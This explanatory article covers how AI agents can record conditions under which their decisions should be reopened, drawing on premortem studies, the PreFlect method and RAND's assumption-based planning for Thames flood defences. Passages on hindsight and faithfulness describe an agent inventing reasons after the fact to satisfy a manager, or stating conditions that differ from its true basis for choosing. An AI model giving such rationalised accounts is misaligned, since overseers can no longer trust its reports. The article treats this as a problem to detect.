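# Training AI Agents to State When Their Decisions Should Be Revisited

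## What a revision condition is and what can go wrong with it

A revision condition is a note attached to a decision that names what would have to change for someone to reopen or reverse it. Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who writes about decisions, calls the conditions people set for themselves "kill criteria". Wharton Global Youth's *5 Tips to Help You Know When It’s Time to Quit* explains her reasoning that a list of signals drawn up in advance protects people from bad decisions in the heat of the moment. Developers now ask the same of AI agents, systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists creating files, acting on the web and delegating tasks to other agents as examples of these actions. An agent often acts days after it decided, or leaves a decision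 standing while the facts behind it change. A revision condition gives a person, a program or another agent a reason to revisit the decision.

Suppose a factory needs 200 safety valves by the 10th of the month and leaves the purchase to an agent. On the 1st, the agent finds two suppliers. Supplier A charges $120 a valve, has a safety certificate and can deliver by the 10th. Supplier B charges $100 a valve, has no certificate and cannot deliver before the 12th. The factory has to test uncertified valves itself, which costs $15 a valve, and if the valves arrive after the 10th, idle machines cost it another $15 a valve. B's valves would therefore cost $130 each, so the agent orders from A. The factory can cancel the order for free until the 7th.

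| Entry | What the agent writes on the 1st |
|---|---|
| Choice | 200 valves from supplier A |
| Alternatives | Supplier B |
| Reasons | A holds a safety certificate and can deliver by the 10th, which outweighs B's lower price |
| Revision conditions | A's certificate lapses; A's confirmed delivery date moves past the 10th; B's price falls below $90 |

The conditions follow from the arithmetic. Without its certificate A costs $135 a valve, more than B's $130, and a late delivery has the same effect. B carries $30 of extra costs, so its price has to drop below $90 before it undercuts A. The certificate, the delivery date and B's price are dependencies of the decision: facts on which it rests. (A permission or an earlier conclusion can be a dependency too.)

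Some papers state the condition in positive form. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "premise" for a condition that must remain true for a decision to stay justified, and *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) calls for every decision record to state what must stay true for its result to hold. A reader would check the same register for "A's certificate stays valid" as for "A's certificate lapses". The price condition is easier to overlook in the positive form, because it concerns the supplier that the agent turned down, and A can become the wrong choice without anything about A changing.

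### Five steps in the life of a condition

First the agent has to write the condition, which means turning a reason into something a reader could observe. If the reason is "A is dependable", the agent has to name an event that would count against it. Small choices of wording matter, which is why the condition in the record refers to A's *confirmed* delivery date. If it referred to the valves failing to arrive, it would not be met until the 11th, four days after the last chance to cancel for free.

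Each condition also needs a source to check (the certificate register, A's messages about the order, B's price list) and a person or program that checks it often enough. A few lines of code can compare B's price with $90. But if the news is that a testing laboratory has lost its licence, checking the certificate may require a reader who understands what that means.

Noticing that a condition holds is a separate step, because most changes do not matter. If B cuts its price from $100 to $95, a fact in the agent's notes is out of date, but A is still the better buy. Lyu and colleagues build their system around the difference between a change in the facts and a change that removes the justification for acting.

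After a condition fires, the agent has to decide again, and it may make the same choice. Suppose A's certificate lapses on the 4th, but B has meanwhile raised its price to $110. A now costs $135 in total and B costs $140, so the order with A stands. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) says a record should state what would defeat the reason for a choice and whether that defeat would reverse the choice or only reopen it. The National Academies' *Adapt Your Decisions* (2026), a chapter of an American guide to decision-making, gives human managers a similar caution. It recommends thinking in advance about what would induce a change of course, but also warns against "hair-trigger change".

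Last, the factory can check whether the conditions were good ones. A false alarm is a condition that fires although the decision should stand, and a miss is a development that makes the decision wrong without any condition firing. The outcome of the purchase is a poor guide to either. If A's lorry breaks down on the 9th, the valves come late, yet no condition could have given warning by the 7th, and the National Academies note that an undesirable outcome does not make the decision wrong. A month in which no condition fires is just as uninformative, because the conditions have not been tested. Researchers address this with perturbations, in which they deliberately change a fact in what they give a model and see whether its choice changes.

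### Why the agent writes the conditions when it decides

Most current agents run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A developer connects the model to tools, such as a web browser or the factory's ordering system, and lets it work through a task step by step. What the model learned about this purchase exists only in the text of the current session. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in a post quoted by VentureBeat that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before." The usual remedy is stored memory, meaning files that outlast the session for the agent to read when it starts again. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a documentation page for developers, includes a standing instruction for the model to assume interruption, because it risks losing any progress it has not written down.

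On the 5th, then, the agent may have little besides its record of the purchase. If it wrote only "ordered from A", a later session can look up both suppliers again, but it cannot recover the reason for choosing A. In *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026), the component that chooses an option also writes the conditions at decision time, because it has the reasons for the choice.

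The other reason is hindsight. Suppose B cuts its price to $85 on the 5th and nobody reacts. On the 12th a manager asks the agent why it stayed with A, and the agent answers that A is more dependable. This may be true, but as Brandes observes, a reader cannot tell an accurate record written later from a rationalisation. By then the agent also knows who is asking and what sort of answer will satisfy them. According to Lumbroso, explanations that serve to win approval typically arise this way, when a reason is produced after the decision for an audience with known expectations. By contrast, anyone can check the condition "B's price falls below $90", dated the 1st, against the price list of the 5th.

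Writing reasons down early has a real but modest advantage, since it rules out only reasons invented to fit events the agent has already seen. An agent can still settle on A first and invent its reasons a second later, in the same session, and the record will look the same as if the reasons had come first.

### Faithful, correct and covering

Whether a set of revision conditions is any good comes down to three questions, and the answers can differ.

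A condition is faithful if it predicts what would change the agent's own choice. The term comes from research on explanations. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses it for how accurately an explanation reflects a model's true reasoning process, and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Nobody can observe the reasoning process directly, so researchers rely on proxies that may capture different aspects of it (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026). For a revision condition, the obvious proxy is behaviour. A tester repeats the original request with A's certificate now expired and checks whether the agent orders from B.

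A condition is correct if the changes it picks out would make the decision wrong, regardless of how the agent would respond to them. For the valves, arithmetic is enough to determine this. Few real decisions can be checked that way, so for the rest someone has to supply a rule or a judgement about which changes should count as making the decision wrong.

A revision condition can be correct but unfaithful. Suppose the agent rightly writes that it would reconsider if A's certificate lapsed, but it actually chose A because A was first in the list of suppliers. When a tester tells it that the certificate has lapsed, it orders from A again. A condition can also be faithful but incorrect. Suppose the record gives B's threshold as $70 when it should be $90, and the agent does stay with A until B's price falls below $70. The factory then overpays whenever B's price is between $70 and $90, but a supervisor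 who reads the record can predict what the agent will do and correct the figure. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the same distinction for explanations in general, where an objectively correct explanation is unfaithful if the model reached its answer in another way. Brandes similarly separates whether a record is true from whether the decision was good, and adds that a good record of a wrong decision lets a reviewer find the error.

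Coverage is a property of the whole set of recorded conditions. It is the share of decision-changing developments that the set catches. Every condition in the valve record could be faithful and correct, and the set could still miss the factory's own customer cancelling the machine that the valves were for. No certificate, date or price would have changed, so no condition would be triggered, and the factory would be about to pay for 200 valves that it cannot use.

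Suppose the agent places 100 such orders in a year and later events make 20 of them wrong. If its conditions fire for 15 of those 20, coverage is 75 percent. If they also fire for 8 of the 80 orders that should stand, the factory gets eight false alarms. The two figures need to be read together, because the single condition "anything changes" would reach 100 percent coverage but send every order back for review.

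### How a revision condition fails

"Market conditions change significantly" is too vague a revision condition. It describes almost any week of the year, so a strict reader would reopen the order every day, while a tired one would stop checking. Automatic checks don't help because, as Brandes notes, they can't distinguish a specific answer from a stock phrase that also fills the field. A rough test is whether a condition written for an order of valves would suit a purchase of office chairs equally well. If it would, it isn't specific enough.

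Other conditions are too extreme and fire too late. They are tempting because they are hard to get wrong. If B's price falls below $40, B is certainly the better buy, but it already was at $90. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) applies two terms to language models from research on counterfactuals (versions of a situation in which some stated fact is different). A counterfactual is valid if the change flips the choice, and minimal if no smaller change would flip it. A price of $40 is valid but far from minimal, while a price of $95 is a smaller change that doesn't flip the choice.

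Sometimes the entry gives the cost of switching instead of a reason to switch: "If A is the wrong choice, cancelling after the 7th costs $2,000." Lumbroso calls such an entry cost-shaped. The figure may be accurate, and the factory will need it when it decides again, but it describes no event to watch for. If the cost did influence the choice, Lumbroso recommends stating it as a dependency and saying what follows if it disappears. The fee comes to $10 a valve, so the agent could write that after the 7th it will keep A unless B is cheaper by more than $10 a valve, and that it will compare the two again if A waives the fee.

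A hidden dependency is harder to repair. All of A's valves come through one port, and on the 3rd the dockers there announce a strike. Their notice mentions neither A nor valves, and the port is not in the record, so no revision condition is triggered until A revises its delivery date, which may well be after the 7th. Careful checking later does not help much. Merimi and colleagues acknowledge that their system can reach only dependencies recorded at decision time, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that cautious checking cannot make up for an omitted premise. The agent could have added the port, but the port depends on its power supply and its customs officers, and the list has no natural end. In *‘Goals Should Come With a Warning’*, Russell reports Duke's answer for human planners, which is to accept that nobody can imagine every factor and to keep going back to the criteria and setting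 new ones.

Even a faultless condition may never be checked. For example, the session ends, the next one deals with a different order, and no one opens the file. Or a program keeps reading B's old price page every hour after B has moved its prices to a new one.

Developers can reduce some of these faults with instructions, for instance by having the agent fill in a form with an observable event and where to look for it. They can also use fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on examples of a particular task. Most of the difficulty in fine-tuning is choosing a standard for good examples. If people grade conditions by how sensible they sound, the model learns to write plausible ones. To reward faithful conditions, trainers have to compare each one with what the agent does once the fact has changed. To reward correct conditions, they need to know which changes really make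 the decision wrong, and to reward coverage, they need a set of changes that the agent did not think of.

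## Premortem experiments: imagining that a plan has failed

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the exercise to bring out problems that people on a project know about but have not mentioned, so it is one possible remedy for hidden dependencies. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) attributes many project failures to people's reluctance to voice their doubts during planning.

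### Klein's procedure

Once the team knows the plan, the leader starts the exercise by announcing that the project has failed spectacularly. In the National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, which takes its instructions from an earlier book by Klein, the leader pretends to see the disaster in a crystal ball that does not reveal the cause. Working alone for a few minutes, each member then writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those that would normally seem impolitic. The members take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the list is complete. After the session, the project manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

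In a premortem, the leader tells the team to assume that the plan has failed, so members who explain why are helping rather than casting doubt on the plan, as they would be in an ordinary review of what might go wrong. Klein describes a session about software for military air-campaign planners. A member who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster method, which they had been reluctant to mention, and the team adopted it.

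Participants in a premortem may feel pressure to impress their colleagues. McDermott (2023) recalls a kickoff meeting she attended as a new graduate, where Klein asked for reasons the project had failed and she wanted to say something insightful to show that she belonged. A reason offered to impress colleagues may still be good, but it can also merely sound good, just as an AI agent can state a revision condition that only sounds sensible.

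### From a reason for failure to a revision condition

Klein's procedure ends with the team improving its plan. He says the exercise also makes a team more alert to early signs of trouble, but none of his steps has the team write those signs down. Writing them down would help with some of the imagined causes of failure. At one company, an executive imagined that a billion-dollar sustainability project had failed because interest waned when the chief executive retired. A project manager can't prevent a retirement, but can list its announcement as a sign to watch for and decide in advance how to respond.

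The valve order shows how to make the conversion. Suppose that on the 1st, before the agent orders from supplier A, a manager tells it that the date is the 12th and the purchase was a disaster, and that it has to explain why.

| Reason for the failure | What the agent can do on the 1st | Revision condition to record |
|---|---|---|
| A's certificate was for a different model of valve | Compare the model numbers | None |
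| Dockers closed the port that A ships through | Ask A about other routes | The dockers' union announces a strike for any day up to the 10th |
| The customer cancelled the machine that the valves were for | Nothing | The customer cancels or suspends its order |

Once the agent has compared the model numbers, it doesn't need to monitor them. It can't know on the 1st whether the dockers will strike, so it has to work backwards from the imagined failure to an event that a reader could observe in time. In that failure, the machines stood idle for lack of valves, which were missing because the port closed after the union gave notice of a strike. The agent should record the notice as the event to watch for, since it may come before the 7th, while the factory can still cancel for free. (Planners at RAND, an American research institute, call such an event a signpost.) It should also record where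 such notices appear and what to do if one does. Late valves from A cost $135 each and B's cost $130, so a strike would make B the better choice, provided that B ships by another route.

A premortem would probably miss one of the conditions in the original record, that B's price falls below $90. The exercise directs attention only to ways the chosen plan could go badly. If B cuts its price, A's valves still arrive on time and still work, so someone imagining a disaster wouldn't think of it, even though the factory would have paid too much.

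### The 30 percent claim

Klein cites one paper in support of the method, published in 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. It studied prospective hindsight, which means imagining that a future event has already occurred. Klein writes that this "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%."

*The premortem*, Collins's review of the evidence, reports that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell and her co-authors did not assess whether the reasons were any good, so Klein was wrong to present a count of reasons as a measure of accuracy. Other organisations have moved further from the original finding. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre Mortem* tells readers that people who imagine an event has already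 occurred have a "30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes", which is a claim about forecasting.

If a team lists thirteen reasons for failure instead of ten, the extra three might include the dock strike, or they might be a flood, a fire and a forged invoice that nobody has grounds to expect. Using the extra reasons as revision conditions could therefore raise coverage or only add false alarms.

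The two instructions that Collins describes also differ in time and certainty. "The valves came late" describes a past event that certainly happened, whereas "the valves may come late" describes a possible future one. "The valves will definitely come late" would separate the two differences, because it is certain but still about the future. The 30 percent figure alone does not show which difference matters. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) favour certainty in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*. Collins reports that they credit the method's effect to the assumption that failure has occurred, together with the focus on reasons for failure. If they are right, a developer who wants an agent to run a premortem only needs a prompt that treats the failure as certain, and need not have the agent pretend to be in the future.

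### What happens to confidence

Veinott and her colleagues gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza outbreak and divided them among five conditions, including a premortem, listing pros and cons, and listing only cons. Collins reports that the premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

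In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) found a similar drop in confidence with a different plan. They asked 53 students to imagine an email from their university that gave them five days to change their passwords after a possible security breach. Some students then imagined that the plan had failed completely, some imagined that it had succeeded completely, and the rest did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the premortem group than in the other two. In a second experiment, with 43 students, the researchers found no significant difference between students who did the premortem alone and those who did it in groups, though a sample that small could easily miss one.

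In a related study, Sanna and Schwarz (2004) reported that students became less overconfident about an exam after listing reasons why they might do poorly. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018) repeated the study in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* and did not find the effect. The students considered a possible failure, whereas a premortem treats failure as certain, so the failed replication does not count directly against the premortem.

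To find out whether premortems improve decisions, researchers have to look at what people do afterward, because lower confidence and a longer list of reasons for failure are not evidence of better decisions. Lower confidence is an improvement only when people were too confident, and a team that drops a sound plan after a premortem has made a worse decision than before.

### What people do afterwards

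*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) found that premortems lowered people's confidence but did not make them more likely to take action, such as doing more research or changing a prediction. It reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total, which Gandhi ran with Maurice Schweitzer and Annie Duke, the proponent of kill criteria. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal, or estimated how many anagrams they would solve. They then imagined failing, or did a comparison exercise such as imagining success, before getting a chance to act.

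They also blamed their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, more often than the comparison groups did. This bias is somewhat useful for writing revision conditions, since a later reader has to watch for outside events. But it could also hide the planner's own mistakes. The factory's choice depends on an estimate that testing B's valves costs $15 each, and a planner who tends to blame the dockers may never write "our testing estimate turns out to be too high."

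Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, found a similar gap between identifying reasons for failure and acting on them in real projects. Ten teams, with 68 members in total, did a premortem early in a year of work on a video game. On average, a team listed 17.8 distinct reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Excessive complexity, such as too many levels, was among the main reasons, yet few teams scaled back their designs. All ten teams did the exercise, so the study does not show what they would have done without it.

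Two other experiments are more encouraging. Collins describes a 2016 trial by Gallop and colleagues, in which 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to replace a torpedo's contact fuse with one that goes off near the target. Some teams brainstormed and others ran a premortem. Expert judges, who did not know which method a team had used, scored the risks for creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams found more risks that scored well on both and proposed more effective changes to the plan.

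The scenario came from a real case, so the judges could also compare each list with the serious risks that the original planners had missed. The premortem teams found more of these risks. Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring coverage, because the judges checked the reasons against events that the participants did not choose. But it used only one scenario, and the teams did not carry out their plans.

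The other experiment did measure performance. In *Premortem light* (2016), 48 officer cadets at Michigan Technological University worked in small teams on six unfamiliar field challenges. They used a short premortem for half of the challenges and their usual way of checking a plan for the other half. With the premortem, they made better plans and fewer errors, got stuck on one approach less often, and took no longer on the course. The teams acted on their plans almost at once, so the result supports using a premortem to repair a plan but is not evidence about decisions that have to be reopened days later.

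### PreFlect: an agent that criticises its plan before acting

Most reflection methods have a language-model agent review its work after something has gone wrong, which is too late if the agent has already deleted an important file. *PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead has the agent criticize its plan before taking the first step.

They add a second agent, the reflector, which runs on the same model in a separate conversation. It receives the task, the plan, the available tools and a summary of the work so far. It then either approves the plan or names the one or two errors most likely to ruin it, giving evidence and explaining the harm each would do. If it finds an error, it rewrites the plan.

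The reflector works from a list of three kinds of error. An agent following a plan may accept an answer without checking it against every condition in the question, rely on a tool that cannot do the job or has already failed, or trust search snippets and summaries without opening the pages. To make the list, Wang and colleagues ran an agent three times on each of 100 questions that require combining several facts, and kept the 32 questions on which it had both succeeded and failed. A language model compared the successful and failed attempts and wrote 68 diagnoses, which further merging and some manual editing reduced to the three kinds. One question was about an actor who was in *Sleepy Hollow* and the last six Harry Potter films. In a failed attempt, the agent chose Richard Griffiths, who was in *Sleepy Hollow* but only some of those six films, while the successful attempts found Michael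 Gambon.

Wang and colleagues tested PreFlect mainly on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of practical problems that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. They also used 100 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. They compared PreFlect with the same agent without reflection and with Reflexion and Self-Refine, two methods that criticise work already done. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

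| Method | GAIA, GPT-4.1 | GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reflection | 46.1 | 50.3 | 72 | 76 |
| Reflexion | 49.7 | 52.7 | 79 | 78 |
| Self-Refine | 49.7 | 50.9 | 78 | 81 |
| PreFlect | 58.2 | 59.4 | 83 | 81 |

With GPT-4.1, PreFlect raised the number of solved GAIA tasks from 76 to 96, and from 5 to 10 on the 26 hardest. The cost rose from $46.31 to $54.48. With Gemini, the gain on the hardest tasks was much smaller, from 9 to 10, and Reflexion matched it. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer of these errors.

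Much of the improvement comes from the list of errors. When Wang and colleagues removed it, the GPT-4.1 score on GAIA fell to 50.3 percent, barely above the scores of methods in which the agent reflects afterwards. A general instruction to look for problems seems to add little unless it comes with a list of problems that have occurred before.

PreFlect also lets the agent re-plan while it is working, and the reflector checks the new plan too. In one GAIA task, the agent spent 14 steps looking for a website that no longer existed. It then proposed to retrieve an image of the site from an internet archive, but the reflector objected that the agent's tools could not fetch images that way. Under the revised plan, the agent read the archived page's source code and found the answer there. Without re-planning, the score fell to 51.5 percent, so criticism before the first step produced less than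 half of the improvement on its own.

It is harder to tell how often the reflector objects to sound plans. It found critical errors in 74 percent of the plans it examined, but the agent without reflection solved 46 percent of the tasks, so some of the rejected plans would probably have worked. The two percentages are not directly comparable, though, because difficult tasks generate more plans.

PreFlect resembles a premortem more in timing than in method. It instructs its reflector to look for errors that "could lead to task failure", as in an ordinary review. It does not tell the reflector that the plan has failed, so the results do not test prospective hindsight.

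PreFlect also keeps no revision conditions. The reflector's last reply contains only the new plan, without the errors it found or the harm it expected from them. The plan may include a lesson, such as an instruction to avoid a website that has refused access, but it doesn't name any later event that should prompt the agent to reconsider the plan. The agent asks for a new plan when it judges that its current approach is not working. That suits questions with fixed answers and a limit of 20 steps. In the valve purchase, however, none of the agent's steps has failed when the dockers give notice on the 3rd, two days after it placed the order. To cover such a case, the reflector would have to return, along with the plan, a list of the dangers that the revision could not remove and the event that would signal each one.

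## Assumption-Based Planning at RAND and the Thames flood plan

In Assumption-Based Planning, which researchers at RAND developed for the US Army, planners start from the plan and look for what its writers took for granted, rather than starting from an imagined failure as in a premortem. They also have to write down which events would show that an assumption no longer holds and who will watch for those events, a step that Klein's premortem procedure lacks.

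The Army wanted to know how it should fight up to 30 years ahead, and its planners had been using current trends to predict a likely future. Dewar, Builder and colleagues explain in *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993) that this approach suits stable times. After the Soviet Union collapsed, no single future was very likely, but planners could still identify what their existing plan depended on.

### Load-bearing and vulnerable assumptions

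Dewar and colleagues define an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's plans or current operations, and they deliberately leave open whether it is well founded. *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution* (Marshall, 2011) quotes US military doctrine that separates assumptions from facts, meaning information known to be true. At RAND, even "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" counts as an assumption, because the figure comes from indirect measurement and could change. The agent buying valves would probably treat A's certificate as a fact on the 1st. But the factory needs the certificate to be valid when the valves arrive, and that future validity is an assumption in RAND's sense.

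An assumption is load-bearing if the plan's success depends heavily on it. The term comes from Dewar's 2002 book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*. The 1993 report calls such assumptions "important" and tests for them with a thought experiment, in which planners imagine that an assumption is false and consider whether the plan would change significantly. By this test, the Army's belief that it would fight alongside allies was not important. The Army had spent a great deal on preparing for joint campaigns, but it would operate in the same way if it had to fight alone. Its belief that its long-range weapons would be effective was important, because the whole plan would be in trouble if they were not.

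An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could overturn it within the period the plan covers. The period matters because almost anything can change eventually. If A's certificate runs for another year, its expiry cannot affect a delivery due on the 10th, although the certifying body could still withdraw it before then. The assumptions worth watching are both load-bearing and vulnerable.

Finding the assumptions is the hard part, since few organisations write them down. For the Army project, the RAND team read the documents behind a draft fighting doctrine and interviewed the people who had developed it. Together they agreed on 23 assumptions, only 15 of which were stated in the documents. The team learned to look for sentences that express a choice, such as "We will stress offensive operations", because a reader can ask what the world would have to be like for that to be the right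 emphasis. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" reveals no assumption, because no army would plan to do the opposite.

Dewar and colleagues also report a failure that supports this advice. They applied the method to a ranked list of everything the Army might want to modernise with unlimited money, and found only very general assumptions, because the people who wrote it had not yet had to give anything up. An agent's record will probably be just as general if it omits the alternatives. The agent could state the condition about B's price only because it had considered B and turned it down.

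To find out which assumptions were vulnerable, the team asked 16 RAND analysts and Army officers to imagine they had slept for 30 years. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing what the Army now did. Fourteen completed all three rounds, in which they saw each other's questions and revised their own. Someone who asks about breakthroughs in weapons technology must think them possible and relevant. The team matched the possible changes raised in the questions with the 23 assumptions and chose four pairs to study further, including one about long-range weapons.

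### What makes a signpost usable

The third step is to set signposts. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly indicates a change in how vulnerable an assumption is. Unlike a prediction, it need not be something the planner expects to happen. The prediction "The dockers probably won't strike" gives nobody anything to do. An agent can record the signpost "The dockers' union announces a strike for any day up to the 10th" even if it thinks a strike very unlikely.

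A review date, such as "look at the order again on the 6th", arrives whatever happens. It can delay a response, since nobody acts on news from the 2nd until the 6th. But a reviewer may notice a change that nobody thought to list, so a plan can benefit from having both a review date and a list of changes that would prompt a review.

Signposts have to be observable, but some assumptions offer nothing clear to observe. In one of the Army's imagined futures, the United Nations had replaced the United States as the world's policeman. Dewar and colleagues thought that even UN interventions in the next seven conflicts would not settle whether this had happened. They recommend weighing the instances for and against in such cases. Signposts for the long-range weapons were easier to find, because rivals usually demonstrate a new technology some time before they can field it. Planners know roughly how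 long that takes, so after a demonstration they can estimate when the assumption will fail.

The people who write a plan are often badly placed to monitor it, so the RAND team also wanted planners to name a suitable organisation to monitor each signpost and check that the monitoring was feasible. An intelligence agency, for example, might monitor signposts about foreign weapons.

An example from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell has all these features. Shell was considering a gas platform in the North Atlantic that would cost billions of dollars and pay off only if gas prices stayed high. European countries had informally agreed to limit the Soviet share of their gas market to 35 percent, and prices could collapse if the countries dropped that limit. Shell's planners reasoned that this would happen only under a reforming Soviet government, and they listed people who might lead one, including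 Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser. The strategist Peter Schwartz told this story in a 1991 book, and a single success reported afterwards is weak evidence of how many of Shell's other signposts were useful.

### Shaping, hedging and warning time

The last two steps are to choose shaping actions, which try to control whether an assumption fails, and hedging actions, which prepare for the possibility that it will. The Army could shape the future of its long-range weapons by paying for research to defeat enemy countermeasures. Shell hedged by cutting the cost of its platform and declining to buy other oil companies at high prices. For the valves, paying A to ship through another port would be a shaping action, and asking B to reserve 200 valves until the 7th would be a hedge.

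The RAND team found hedges by describing a world in which the assumption had already failed, planning for that world, and picking out the steps worth taking immediately. Like a premortem, this treats a plausible failure as certain. Hedges can also do harm. Dewar and colleagues give the example of someone facing a wild animal, who should stand still and look fierce. Backing away to get a head start is a hedge in case that fails, but it may provoke the attack.

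No organisation can take every precaution at once, so planners need to know which ones can wait. They estimate how soon the assumption could fail, how much warning there would be, and how long the precaution would take to work. If the warning would leave enough time for the precaution to work, they can wait for the signpost. If there would be no warning, they can wait only if the precaution would still help after the assumption failed. Otherwise they should consider acting now.

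If a strike notice comes on the 3rd, the factory still has four days to cancel its order for free, so the agent can safely wait to see whether one comes. A lorry breakdown on the 9th would come without warning, so the agent has to arrange any protection against it on the 1st, for instance by asking A to deliver on the 8th.

### From signposts to pathways

Policy researchers later adapted these ideas for public decisions that last for decades. In their work on adaptive policy-making, Warren Walker and colleagues paired signposts with triggers. A signpost is the information a government tracks, and a trigger is the value at which it takes an action agreed in advance. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues added the adaptation pathway, a sequence of measures in which each is replaced before it reaches its tipping point. That is their term for the point at which a measure stops meeting its objective.

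The trigger has to come before the tipping point by at least the time it takes to plan and build a replacement. If a flood barrier will stop being adequate in 2070 and a new one takes 30 years, the government must decide by 2040.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London's flood defences provide a long-running test of this approach. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable steel gates in the east of the city, closes when forecasters expect a dangerous tide. Walls and embankments upstream hold back ordinary high tides. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published a plan for the whole estuary in 2012. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first ten years, reports that the defences protect 1.42 million people.

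The agency monitors ten indicators:

- sea level
- extreme water levels
- river flows
- the condition of the defences
- the operation of the barrier
- people, property and policy
- erosion and deposition
- habitat
- social, cultural and commercial value
- attitudes to flood risk

According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, it checks the indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten.

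The clearest signpost is how often the barrier closes. As the sea rises, more high tides would spill over the upstream walls if the barrier stayed open, so the agency has to close it more often. Each closure leaves less time for maintenance, and the agency has set a threshold of 50 closures a year on average. The planned action is to raise the upstream walls before the average reaches 50, so that the agency can let higher tides through. The agency has already fixed the new wall heights and will adjust only the dates of the work.

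The first full update of the plan came out in 2023. The table combines the original deadlines with those in the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* and its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*.

| Action | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise the defences upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
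| Choose how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the upgrade or replacement working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise the upstream defences again | 2100 | 2090 |

The first upstream deadline moved by 15 years, although the barrier was far below its limit. In the 2021 review, the agency found no statistically significant increase in closures. Only three years had more than ten closures, 2000–01 (24), 2002–03 (20) and 2013–14 (50), when the winter was stormy. The limit applies to the average, so one year with 50 closures does not breach it. The sea had risen by about 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990, close to the projections in the original plan.

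The agency's outlook had changed because it had adopted a higher projection of future sea level and a higher estimate of the baseline tides. A program that compared each year's closures with 50 would have reported nothing. So planners with long lead times may have to predict when a threshold will be crossed, even though a signpost is not itself a prediction.

The deadline for deciding the barrier's future moved for a different reason. The new barrier still had to be working by 2070, but the agency now allowed 30 years for approval, design and construction instead of 20. A revision condition can therefore become useless without any change in the thing it describes. If A moved its free-cancellation deadline from the 7th to the 4th, a strike notice on the 5th would come too late to cancel for free, even though nothing about the dockers had changed.

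The Environment Agency also used the update to reconsider its 2012 preference for two of the barrier options. By 2023 the options' costs and benefits had moved closer together, so it decided to keep every option open. The agency says it will need rights to land for all of them until it chooses, which is expensive in a part of England where land is in high demand.

### An earlier end for the barrier

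In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that senior agency officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. According to Greenwich Wire (2026), the officials said this was because the agency was using the gates more often than anticipated. Rosanes adds in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that this use has made the structure degrade faster.

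From 2070, the barrier will no longer be adequate against storm tides. The officials were worried about wear, which could also make the same assumption fail. The agency had been monitoring the wear, and in 2021 it judged the machinery to be highly reliable. But its test for a rising trend in closures could not show whether the barrier was already closing more often than the two or three times a year its builders had expected. PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* puts the average since the mid-2000s at six or seven closures a year.

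If the officials are right, the agency's 2040 deadline for a decision is wrong too. Counting back 30 years from 2050–2060 puts the decision in 2020–2030, and counting back the original plan's 20 years puts it in 2030–2040. A decision in 2040 would be in time only if the work took 20 years and wasn't needed until 2060.

The Thames plan shows that an organisation can keep monitoring its signposts for more than a decade. The Environment Agency reviewed the plan's indicators in 2016 and 2021, and in August 2026 it added a summary of the 15-year review to the plan's main web page, *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). But the update due in 2022 came out late, in April 2023, and the agency cancelled a survey of public attitudes to flooding because of the pandemic.

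### Assumptions that nobody lists

It is much harder to establish whether planners watch the right things. Dewar and colleagues concede that following a single plan cannot prove the method works, because there is no competing plan to compare it with. They propose to judge the method by whether planners find it useful, and call it a success on that basis. This is a weak test, since planners could find a list of assumptions useful even if it omits the one that later fails and ruins their plan.

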